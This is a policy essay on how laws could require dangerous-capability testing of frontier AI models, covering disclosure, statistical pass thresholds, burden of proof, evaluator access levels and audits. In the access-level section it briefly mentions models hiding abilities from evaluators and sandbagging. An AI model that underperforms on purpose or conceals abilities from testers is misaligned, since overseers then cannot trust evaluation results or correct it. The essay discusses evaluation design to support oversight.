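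In March 2025, the EU's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dropped key performance indicators, which are set measures for judging compliance, and strengthened the reporting duties instead. One of the draft's principles suggests why. It says measures should be specific but hard to circumvent, and gives avoiding unnecessary "proxy terms or metrics" as an example. A developer can meet a target for the number of tests, for instance, by running many poor ones. The drawback is that the AI Office has to read long reports and judge their quality, when it might have compared a few numbers.

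The draft also suggests referring to outside sources that change with the technology, such as consensus standards. This is a form of delegation, in which the legislature sets the aim and someone else writes the details. The main dispute is over who should write them.

In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend an approach in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify their claims. They argue that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. They also count the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. A vague framework is easy to keep current but almost impossible to violate, whereas a detailed one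 gives the state something to check but commits the company to methods that may soon be out of date.

This kind of flexibility works only if someone checks compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to do so, leaving enforcement dependent on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Governor Newsom's November 2026 recommendations go further. They propose that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of letting companies set their own, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

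A law can reconcile these positions by being strict about evidence and flexible about methods. For example, it can require every developer to report its margin of error without specifying which hacking test to run.

### Could a statute cite NIST?

The most obvious text for an American statute to cite is NIST AI 800-2, NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on benchmark evaluations. Its three sections cover choosing benchmarks that suit the evaluation's purpose, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. A court or regulator could use practices like these to decide whether a developer had run a benchmark competently.

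But NIST wrote the draft for voluntary use and calls its practices preliminary. They cover only automated benchmarks, which NIST says cannot meet every evaluation objective. A law that required developers to follow only AI 800-2 would leave out expert red-teaming and uplift studies. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on AI 800-2 and has similar gaps. It also excludes the interpretation of results, where many of the mistakes in policy debate occur.

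NIST released another draft, AI 200-2, in August 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method in the draft that organisations can use to build evaluations around their own objectives. The method may produce better tests, but a regulator would find it hard to enforce because the organisation chooses the objectives.

A California law requires AI auditors who register with the state to supply an operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). The requirement makes auditors say which standards they use without writing any one edition into law.

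A statute that cites a particular edition of NIST's guidance will go out of date. One that cites the guidance "as amended" lets NIST change the law without a legislative vote, which may conflict with constitutional limits on delegation in some places. A safer course is to have the state's own agency adopt each new edition after public consultation, and to let developers depart from it if they explain why. The agency then needs staff who can judge those explanations.

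### How can a law require effort?

A law can tell developers to match a particular attacker, to spend a minimum amount, or to disclose what they tried.

Matching the testing effort to an attacker's suits laws on misuse best, because it ties the effort to the threat. The EU Code takes this approach but lets the developer decide who the attacker is. A law could instead have the regulator describe an attacker for each risk, such as a criminal group with experienced programmers and $1 million. This approach would still help little with hostile states or models that act on their own.

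A minimum budget is easier to check and would at least rule out token efforts, but spending is a poor measure of effort, and the right amount changes quickly.

Disclosing how a test was run takes little work and lets another team try to beat the result. The International Network wants evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. A law could also require developers to report how much the last doubling of the computing budget raised the score. Suppose a model solves 30% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 36% with 50 million. A regulator who saw only the 36% would not know that the score was still rising. If each doubling kept adding six points, the model would solve 48% with 200 million.

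METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn general wording into procedures. METR wrote it in the voice of a fictional company and based it mainly on the EU Code. METR does not present it as an ideal framework.

| What the Code asks for | What the invented company does |
|---|---|
| Lighter tests during development | Tests the model whenever effective compute doubles, after each later phase of training, and before giving the model new tools |
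| Measurable levels of risk | Sets a level for hacking at which the model has a 50% success rate on challenges that take a typical expert eight hours |
| Qualified testers | Includes people with relevant research, published evaluations or three years of applied experience |
| Adequate access and information | Gives testers a version with few safeguards and tells them whether anyone spent at least a working week on elicitation for complex agent tasks |

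The company also has to tell its testers about anything that could make their results too low, such as whether the model is much more capable with a tool the testers don't have, or whether any training might have reduced a dangerous ability without this being obvious. These requirements are valuable because the company may be the only one that knows the answers. A legislator could copy them into a statute almost unchanged.

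The eight-hour level is less ready to copy into a law. AISI's estimates of time horizons for hacking rose sharply with a larger token budget, so the same model could fall above or below eight hours depending on the budget. The definition therefore also needs to specify a token budget.

A law can combine these approaches. It can set the aim by describing an attacker, prevent token efforts with a modest minimum, and use disclosure to show whether the developer took the aim seriously.

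### What should developers disclose?

To check a result thoroughly, another team needs the tasks, the model version, the prompts, the harness, the scoring rules and the transcripts. The International Network also recommends keeping the logs of any language model used for scoring, identifying the exact version of the test code, and labelling each run as debugging or final. Those labels make it harder for a developer to run a test several times and report only the result it likes best.

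Publishing all of this would be dangerous. A regulator may need to see the prompt that got the most useful answer about a virus, but an attacker could use it too. Publishing test questions that are still in use would also spoil the test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests publishing general facts about risks while handling specific vulnerabilities carefully, with advance notice to those who can fix them.

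The report takes a similar approach to commercial secrets. Publishing what competitors already know does little harm. Developers can give more sensitive material to the government, provided the government can keep it safe. An agency that holds transcripts from every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies. An agency that can't yet protect such records could inspect the most sensitive ones at the developer's premises instead of taking copies.

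The report argues that companies could disclose much more at little cost, since they already produce much of the information for themselves. This is convincing for scores, sample sizes and margins of error, but less so for elicitation methods, because a company may have spent a great deal on a harness that its rivals lack. The regulator needs to know how that harness affected the score, but a general description is usually enough for the public.

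American legislators also have to consider free speech, because a disclosure duty compels a company to speak. According to the report, courts are more likely to uphold such a duty if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the duty isn't too burdensome. Requiring a developer to disclose how many times a model attempted a task is therefore probably legally safer than requiring it to declare how dangerous the model is.

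### Redrafting a weak clause

Suppose a bill contains this clause:

> Developers shall test models for dangerous capabilities using recognised benchmarks.

A developer could comply by running popular question sets that barely mention weapons. The clause would also apply to a student with a home-made chatbot. Five changes would make the clause much stronger.

The first change settles who must test, and when:

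> (1) A developer shall test each covered model before releasing it. A model is covered if its training used more than 10²⁶ calculations, or if the agency designates it because tests show its abilities are similar to a covered model's. The developer shall keep records that support its count of those calculations.

This exempts the student and lets the agency deal with small but capable models. But the agency needs some staff time to look for such models, and small developers have less certainty. The agency will also sometimes find a dangerous model only after its release.

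Next, the clause needs to replace "dangerous capabilities" with particular risks:

> (2) The tests shall assess whether the model could help a person without specialist training make a weapon capable of causing mass casualties, and whether it could break into the networks of essential services on its own or help an attacker do so by supplying skills the attacker lacks. The agency may add other risks by regulation.

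A developer can no longer choose a convenient meaning of "dangerous". The words about supplying skills cover a model that can help a criminal but cannot complete an attack alone. The drawback is that developers may ignore any danger the list omits until the agency adds it. This version omits loss of control, for example, and a legislature that worries about it should add it now.

The phrase "recognised benchmarks" has two faults. It doesn't say who has to recognise them, and it allows a developer to use benchmarks alone when another kind of test would be better. A replacement could read:

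> (3) The developer shall use methods that the agency has approved for each risk, or explain in writing why another method gives better evidence. It shall also explain how each result bears on the risk. When it uses automated benchmarks, it shall follow the edition of NIST AI 800-2 that the agency has adopted.

The second sentence addresses construct validity by requiring a developer to connect its score to the risk in the statute. The agency can change the approved methods without a new law, but it might approve poor ones or take too long to replace them. Developers will also sometimes use the exception to avoid a demanding test.

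Nothing so far stops a developer from running a good test badly, so the clause needs a duty about effort:

> (4) The developer shall try to bring out at least as much of the model's ability as the attacker the agency describes for that risk could. It shall also test a version of the model trained not to refuse requests. It shall report how much the last doubling of the computing budget raised each score.

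This makes it harder to present a model's refusal or a small testing budget as a lack of ability, but testing will be considerably more expensive. The developer also has to guard a version of its model that would help anyone who stole it, and the agency has to describe attackers without revealing secret intelligence.

The last change lets other people check the work:

> (5) The developer shall give the agency secure access to its full logs, including failed runs and discarded settings, and keep them for ten years. It shall publish a description of the tasks, the number of attempts, the results with margins of error, and the tools, budget and safeguards used. It may leave out information that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, but shall state what kind of information it has left out and why.

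Without this duty, the agency would have to take the developer's word that it had met its other duties. The drawbacks are the burden of storage, the risk of a leak and arguments about what counts as a trade secret. Because the agency sees everything, it can challenge an omission that seems meant to avoid embarrassment.

If a legislature can pass only one of these changes, it should probably choose the disclosure duty. That duty costs much less than the duty about effort, and it lets outsiders see which tests a developer ran and how, so they can point out a badly chosen benchmark or a tiny budget.

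## What should the law attach to a test result?

The redrafted clause tells developers how to test a model and what to disclose. It doesn't say what happens if a test shows that the model can break into a hospital's network. A legislature could make the developer publish the result, notify a regulator, add safeguards, limit who may use the model, or delay or cancel its release. These consequences need different amounts of evidence because banning a model over a mistaken result does far more harm than publishing that result.

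| Consequence | Cost if the model is actually harmless | Evidence that should be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer has to explain or correct an alarming figure | Any competent test, reported with its margin of error |
| Notice to a regulator | Officials spend time on the wrong model | Signs that the model may be near a threshold |
| Required safeguards | The model refuses some legitimate requests | Tests that cannot rule the ability out |
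| Restricted access | Most users, including defenders, lose a useful tool | Success on realistic tasks, or strong reason to expect it |
| Delay | The developer loses sales and perhaps its lead | The same, plus doubts about the safeguards |
| Prohibition | Everyone loses the model's benefits for good | Repeated results from separate teams, and reason to think milder measures would fail |

Suppose an attack would cost $10 billion. Safeguards that cost $20 million and would prevent half of such attacks are worth having if the chance of an attack without them is above 0.4%. A delay that costs $1 billion is worth having only if that chance is above 10%, even if the delay would certainly prevent the attack.

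Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Holden Karnofsky, who led a later rewrite of the company's safety policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that more than nine months later, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence of a high risk that the model would help people with weapons. The safeguards were a reasonable response to that uncertainty. A ban based on the same evidence would have kept the model off the market for most of a year without anyone showing that it was dangerous.

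### Setting a numerical limit

Suppose a law is meant to keep models off the market if they can solve at least 20% of a certain kind of break-in task. An agency tests each model on 100 independent tasks and bars its release if it solves 20 or more. A model that would solve a share p of all such tasks has this chance of passing:

P(pass) = Σ C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to 19

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 100. The table gives the chance that the agency bars a model under this rule and under two stricter ones.

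| Model's true success rate | Barred at 20 or more | Barred at 15 or more | Barred at 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 27.8% |
| 15% | 10.7% | 54.3% | 94.5% |
| 20% | 54.0% | 92.0% | 99.8% |
| 22% | 72.2% | 97.0% | 99.9% |

With the trigger at 20, a model with a true rate of 22% passes 27.8% of the time. Lowering the trigger to 10 cuts that to about 0.05%, but the agency then bars a model with a true rate of 8% in 27.8% of cases. With a trigger of 15, the agency rarely misjudges either model, but it would bar a model with a true rate of 15% more than half the time, even though the law was meant to allow it.

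The gap between the trigger and the 20% limit is a safety margin. Without one, the public bears most of the harm from chance errors in testing. A wide margin shifts that harm to developers of permissible models and their customers. A larger test reduces the harm to both groups. With 1,000 tasks and a trigger of 20%, the 22% model would get through only about 6% of the time.

Small differences in wording also matter. If the law barred models that score "above 20%" instead of "20% or more", the 22% model would pass the 100-task test 36.6% of the time.

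This margin covers only chance. A drafter may want a further margin for abilities the testers missed and for improvements before the next test, but nobody knows how to calculate it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, originally called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. In October 2024 the company replaced that figure with informal estimates. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one field were not designed to establish the original buffer. A legislature can still choose a number, but it should treat the choice as a policy judgement and review it as evidence accumulates.

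### Who carries the burden of proof?

Suppose the law accepts a 5% risk of error on the 100-task test. If the developer has to prove that its model is below the 20% limit, it can release the model only with a score of 13 tasks or fewer. If the agency has to prove that the model is above the limit, it can bar the model only with a score of 28 or more. Scores from 14 to 27 are inconclusive, so whether the model can be released depends on who has the burden of proof.

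Who carries the burden of proof also affects how large a test developers choose to run. With only ten tasks, a model exactly at the limit would fail all ten 10.7% of the time, so a developer who carries the burden could not meet it even with a score of zero. If the agency carries the burden, a model could solve four of the ten and still go on sale. Developers therefore have a reason to run large tests when they carry the burden and small ones when they don't. Developers also know the model best and usually pay for the testing, which is another reason to give them the burden.

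A developer may be unable to prove that a harmless model is safe, so a law could shift the burden of proof to the agency as the consequences get heavier. To avoid safeguards, the developer would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The agency could delay a release on an inconclusive result for a fixed period, say 60 days, but would have to prove the danger to extend the delay or impose a ban. The EU AI Act puts a similar burden on providers of general-purpose models above a computing threshold, who have to argue that their models should not carry extra duties for systemic risk.

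Putting the burden on developers doesn't stop them from testing badly. Suppose a model solves 30% of tasks with a good harness and 15% with a poor one. If the trigger is 20 tasks, the agency would bar the model 99% of the time with the good harness and 11% of the time with the poor one. A larger test with the poor harness would make things worse, because the developer would almost always get a falsely reassuring result.

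A developer could also keep testing until its model passed by luck. If the 22% model took three 100-task tests with fresh tasks each time, it would have a 62% chance of passing at least one. The law should count every final run and require the developer to say in advance how many it will do. It should also treat a test done with less than the required effort as inconclusive, whatever the score. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices developers make in testing, to make those choices visible without dictating them. That could help an agency notice when a developer stopped testing as soon as it got a result it liked.

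### When to test again

A result goes out of date when the developer trains the model further, gives it new tools or lets it use more computing power. A result can also go out of date when the model stays the same but someone finds a better way to test it.

Fixed intervals are simple to enforce, but they can make testing worse. Anthropic's policy originally required a full assessment every three months. The company found that this pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and it once finished an assessment three days late because staff were improving their elicitation. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* records that in 2024 the company began requiring a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements.

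A rule that requires a retest only after a major change avoids needless work, but a developer can avoid the retest by dividing a large change into small ones. Fifteen updates that each raise effective compute by 10% together raise it about fourfold. The rule should measure change since the last full test, not since the last update.

Developers may also fail to notice improvements that outsiders make, or prefer not to look for them. An agency should be able to order a retest when someone publishes a harness that greatly improves a similar model's performance. The safest rule is to require a retest after a major change, an agency order or six months, whichever comes first.

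Retesting is much less useful for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. These models therefore need a wider safety margin at release.

### Forecasting the next threshold

Safeguards take time to build, so it helps to know when a developer will need them. In March 2026, the Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office meets companies that have signed the EU Code, discussed how to forecast when models will reach higher levels of risk. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, one option was to combine companies' estimates into an industry-wide forecast.

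Suppose a law sets a threshold at hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours, and today's best model has a time horizon of two hours. The horizon has to double twice to reach the threshold. That would take eight months if horizons double every four months, and a year if they double every six. Both forecasts assume that testers keep the same token budget, since a larger one could push today's model past the threshold immediately.

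Combining forecasts would make it harder for a developer to put off its duties by predicting slow progress for itself. But an average can hide how close the leading company is. If three developers expect to reach the threshold in 6, 18 and 24 months, the average is 16 months, but the first model would arrive ten months before that. The agency should see the individual forecasts as well as the average.

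Forecasts like these are good enough to justify a law requiring a developer to start preparing safeguards, which will probably be useful even if the predicted date is wrong, but they are too uncertain to justify barring a model that has not yet shown the ability.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Without a law, a company that attaches a heavy consequence to its own tests may lose business to rivals that don't. Anthropic's policy included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that commitment in February 2026.

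Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that its tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and rivals to act, but ambiguous results made a weak case for action, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness. Some of the safeguards it would need later were also ones that no company could put in place alone. RAND, for example, describes its highest level of security for model weights as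 "currently not possible".

Karnofsky's reason matters even more to legislators. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. He had argued for the change for about a year, so he had an interest in describing the old policy's faults, but the incentive he describes is easy to believe. A law that let developers judge their own results and banned models that failed would create the same incentive.

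The new policy requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports every three to six months and to set public safety goals, which it does not treat as firm commitments. Anthropic still promises to delay development if necessary in two situations involving highly capable models: when it has a significant lead, and when all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Version 3.4, from July 2026, also makes a very weak promise to "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

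Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They say an actual pause would have been a credible warning, and they doubt that a report admitting to high risk while defending a release would get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that METR's Chris Painter warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company can rationalise one small step after another.

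Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the update more favourably. The old policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones, and they had doubted that the company would ever pause. They think it is better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it won't keep. OpenAI's later decisions to pause some work on Astra and postpone GPT-6.1 Astra show that developers sometimes accept delays, but nothing obliged its competitors to wait.

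Anthropic's argument about competition is a good reason both to doubt voluntary pledges and to pass a law that binds every developer selling in the same market. The company's policy says that third-party oversight of all the relevant developers is probably the best way to put its recommendations for the industry into practice.

A law that only requires companies to follow their own frameworks would not solve the problem, because a company can rewrite its framework. Anthropic uses a separate document to meet its legal duties, so the February change did not automatically weaken those duties. A legislature could still require developers to give notice and reasons before they weaken a framework, and forbid them to weaken it while the agency is reviewing a model.

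The law also has to settle whether a developer may defend a risky release by pointing to rivals that are just as risky. In July 2026, the AI Office said that companies could rely on such "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. That limit is sensible because if every developer could use the argument freely, each could cite the others and none would have to stop.

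### Is review without consequences oversight?

In May 2026 the White House was considering an order to create a working group of executives and officials to develop options for giving the government early access to new models. Under one option, security and intelligence officials would oversee a review of each model, though the review would not necessarily block a release. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. The federal testing programme proposed in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is open to the same objection, because the bill sets no pass mark.

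A review without the power to block a release can still do some good. If officials learn in March that a model due out in April can exploit common hospital software, they can warn hospitals to update it. The review would also leave a record that a court could use later. But if the developer ignored the finding, officials could not stop the release, and the developer would know that from the start.

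Karnofsky's experience points to the opposite danger, since too heavy a consequence puts pressure on whoever interprets the test. A legislature could avoid both problems by giving the agency a range of powers and a duty to use its judgement. For example, after an alarming result the agency could have 30 days to require safeguards, restrict access or delay the release, or to explain in writing why none is necessary. The developer could appeal, and the agency would publish its decision with any dangerous details removed. No score would lead automatically to a ban, so a developer would have less reason to hide a bad one. The agency would still need expertise and enough independence to make unpopular decisions.

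## Who should run the tests, and with what access?

An agency deciding how to respond to an alarming test result will want to know who ran the test. Developers run most tests, but they also want to sell the model. Outsiders have less reason to hope for a reassuring result, but they usually get less access to the model and need the developer's permission to get any before release.

| Tester | Expertise | Access | Independence | Legal authority |
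|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model and its training best | Everything, from the start of training | Least, because it profits from a release | Can halt its own release |
| Private evaluator | Often deep in one field, such as hacking | What the developer grants | Depends on developers for access and often for pay | None, unless a law grants it |
| Academic | Strong on methods | Usually only released models | Usually high, though some take company funding | None |
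| Government institute | May know from secret intelligence what attackers can do | What the developer grants or the law requires | Free of developers, but not of politicians | Varies by country |

The EU's AI Office can run its own evaluation of a model without the developer's consent. AISI and CAISI, the British and American institutes, have mostly relied on developers to cooperate.

Since no group is strongest in every column, a law can divide the work. Developers would run most of the tests, outside evaluators would repeat or challenge the ones a release depends on, and a government body would have the power to compel access. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expects outsiders to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise. Independent evaluators will still get bad results from a bad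 benchmark, though, and the Center warns that building tests that reliably measure what assessors want remains "notoriously difficult".

Outside assessors don't always check a developer's work independently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between assessors who use a different method to test a developer's safety conclusions and those who add expertise or staff to the developer's own assessment. If a statute counted both as independent testing, a developer could comply by paying a biologist to write some of the virology questions for its own tests.

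### Three levels of access

The EU Code requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the level before it.

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | What the results can support |
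|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts, read the answers and chain of thought, use a version that doesn't refuse, switch off filters | The model's standing instructions, topics left out of its training data, brief statements about internal tests | Basic assurance that there are no obvious dangers |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Train the model on their own data, change how it chooses words, see the probability of each word | How the developer ran its own tests | A better estimate of the most the model can do |
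| AL3, "white-box" | Read and alter the model's internal activity, inspect its filters directly | Full test reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data | The most accurate estimate, and a check on the developer's claims |

At AL1, testers can prove that a model can break into a practice network by watching it do so. If it fails, their only evidence comes from the prompts and tools they chose, and the model might have succeeded with better ones.

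One advantage of AL2 is that testers can measure rare behaviour without waiting for it to happen. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a particular dangerous instruction. Testers who can only send prompts would need about three million attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. If they can see the probability of each token, they can calculate the chance directly:

log P(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + …

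This figure is the chance that the model produces one exact wording. The model might phrase the same instruction in many other ways, so the true risk is higher.

The other, more important advantage of AL2 is that testers can train the model, which is what brought out the hidden abilities in AISI's auditing game. So although AL1 is enough for an outsider to show that a model has a dangerous ability, a law that relies on outsiders to support a rule-out claim should require at least AL2.

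The case for requiring AL3 is weaker, though AL3 could help detect sandbagging. As of January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. But a regulator could require only part of AL3. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can offer more access on one dimension than another, and full transcripts would help outsiders check a developer's claims even without white-box access.

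More access also means more risk. A dishonest evaluator could plan a real attack using a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and an honest one could carry trade secrets from one client to the next. Even the probabilities a model assigns to words can help someone work out its size and design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with methods other industries use, such as temporary accounts, secure rooms and records of who opened which file. Testers can do much of the work through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues argue by analogy and did not test their claim, but they make a reasonable case that developers can provide AL2 today.

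### The EU Code's terms

Under the Code, "appropriate" access can meet any of three standards: best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods. Based on what companies had disclosed, Charnock and colleagues interpret these as AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, but the AI Office could disagree. They note that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

The Code is more concrete about time, giving 20 business days as an example. Charnock and colleagues treat this as a minimum, even at AL1, and report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. They say that evaluators with one to three weeks can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. During a longer period, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version different from the one evaluators tested. A law could require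 evaluators to repeat a small set of tests on the final version.

Evaluators also need enough computing power for long runs and repeats. The Code requires an adequate compute budget but sets no figure, so a developer could give testers four weeks of access but too few tokens to make good use of the time. The Code also requires testers to match what likely misusers could do, which gives the AI Office some basis for objecting.

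Developers that have signed the Code must have independent outsiders evaluate a model before release, in addition to their own tests. The Code exempts "similarly safe" models, as well as developers that search early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. Those developers must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the model's risks are acceptable.

This exemption is hard to avoid while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers a reason not to search hard for one. A developer that offers three days of access and a low fee may well find no suitable evaluator. The AI Office should ask when the search began, whom the developer approached and what terms it offered. A stricter law could require the developer to notify the regulator before relying on the exemption, so that a government institute could do the evaluation instead.

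### Auditing a company or testing a model

The new American laws mostly concern compliance audits. Unlike the tests in earlier sections, which measure what a model can do, these audits check whether a company did what the law or its own policy required. If a developer promises only to run an easy set of virology questions, it can pass an audit by running them and recording the score honestly, even if a tester finds that the model is dangerous.

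California's two laws of September 2026 both define a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. One of the laws regulates the auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). It requires the state to set up a public registry by January 2029, and from then on nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Auditors must follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist, and keep their evidence for ten years.

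The audit report has to describe any deficiencies, the limits of the audit and any important gaps in the auditor's access. Knowing about those gaps would be very useful to a regulator, but the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the company it audited, not to the state or the public.

SB 813 creates a more select group of auditors, called "independent verification organizations", that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. The state must publish criteria for designating them by January 2028, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Each organization must submit a yearly report on its methods and funding sources. But the law doesn't require any developer to hire one.

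An analysis for the California Assembly describes an earlier version of SB 813 in which a covered audit could also be an assessment against an "advanced safety standard", which might have included tests of the model itself. Under a still earlier version, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and to choose the most lenient certifier. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it.

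Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that material modifications count towards the total. From January 2028, developers covered by the law with annual revenue above $500 million must undergo a compliance audit every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first US law to require such audits. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) adds that the law covers auditors' access and the publication of results, which makes it stronger than AB 1405 on disclosure.

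In other respects the Illinois law closely follows those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer still writes the safety framework, and an audit against a vague framework is easy to pass. But the audit adds a regular check on whether developers keep their promises, which ARI had found missing from California's SB 53. The definition of deployment in the bill's text, published by the Illinois General Assembly, also helps testers. It excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation, so a developer can share a model early without triggering the duties that come with a release.

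Some of the first audits may take place before anyone has settled what a qualified auditor is. Illinois developers will need auditors starting the month California's criteria for expert verifiers are due, and a year before California's registry has to open.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would put testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports the bill and that Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote in September. A federal duty to test models would fill a gap that compliance audits leave if it also set a standard for the tests.

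### Who pays the evaluator?

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators feel they must watch what they say because they want developers to "let us back in". She wonders what they leave out of their reports as a result.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond sellers paid the agencies that rated their bonds and could effectively shop around for the rating they wanted. AI evaluators may be in a weaker position than the rating agencies were, because a developer can withhold access to the model as well as the fee.

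California's laws deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest. SB 813 directs the state to consider whether a verifier refuses any payment that depends on its findings. AB 1405 forbids auditors to assess their own work or to assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months. It also bars individual auditors from seeking a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the enacted law dropped that rule, so they can start negotiating for a job as soon as the audit ends.

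None of these rules removes the incentive Bauer-Kahan describes. Suppose an evaluator expects $5 million of future work from a developer and thinks a harsh report would make losing it 20 percentage points more likely. A harsh report would then cost the evaluator $1 million in expected revenue, even if its fee for this job is fixed.

Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund, which would then pay the evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Much would depend on who controls the fund. If developers choose the evaluators together, a harsh evaluator might lose work from every developer at once. If a government agency chooses, it needs protection from political pressure. Assigning evaluators by lottery from a list of qualified ones would reduce both problems, though without a separate list for each type of risk, a hacking specialist might be sent to test for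 biological risks.

Pooled funding would not help an evaluator if the developer cut off its access. In a reply to a comment on the forum post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood Research says that losing official relationships with developers would be a pity but would not threaten the organisation's existence. Few evaluators who test unreleased models are that independent. A law can protect them by giving qualified evaluators a right of access and by requiring a developer that ends an evaluator's access to explain why to the regulator.

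In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to do some of this voluntarily. They want developers to use several evaluation groups, give each the same access as the company's own safety staff, and leave the evaluators in full control of what they publish. Using several groups matters most, because a developer would find it harder to punish one group for a finding that the others had confirmed.

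### Should the state license verifiers?

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* makes the case for licensed verifiers. The campaign group, which helped lawmakers in Illinois and California with their bills, compares these verifiers to the accounting firms that check large companies' books. Investors trust the accounts because the firm that signs them risks its reputation, and a single client's fraud can destroy the firm, as Enron's destroyed Arthur Andersen. A licence would let a state exclude incompetent auditors and remove those who break the rules. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which its legislators could consider in early 2027.

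Supporters also want verifiers to check that safeguards work. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes this as the aim of SB 813, which the organisation Fathom sponsored. Licensing would suit that aim because a regulator with few technical staff could rely on approved specialists instead of judging every evaluator from scratch.

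The Enron case is an odd argument for auditing, though. Andersen lost its business only after investors had lost their money, so the threat to its reputation had not been enough to protect them. Accountants also have detailed rules for what correct books look like, and evaluators have no comparable rules for judging whether a model is dangerous. Licensing evaluators too early could give weak methods official approval. California has tried to avoid this by stating that registration is not an endorsement, but companies will probably advertise it as one.

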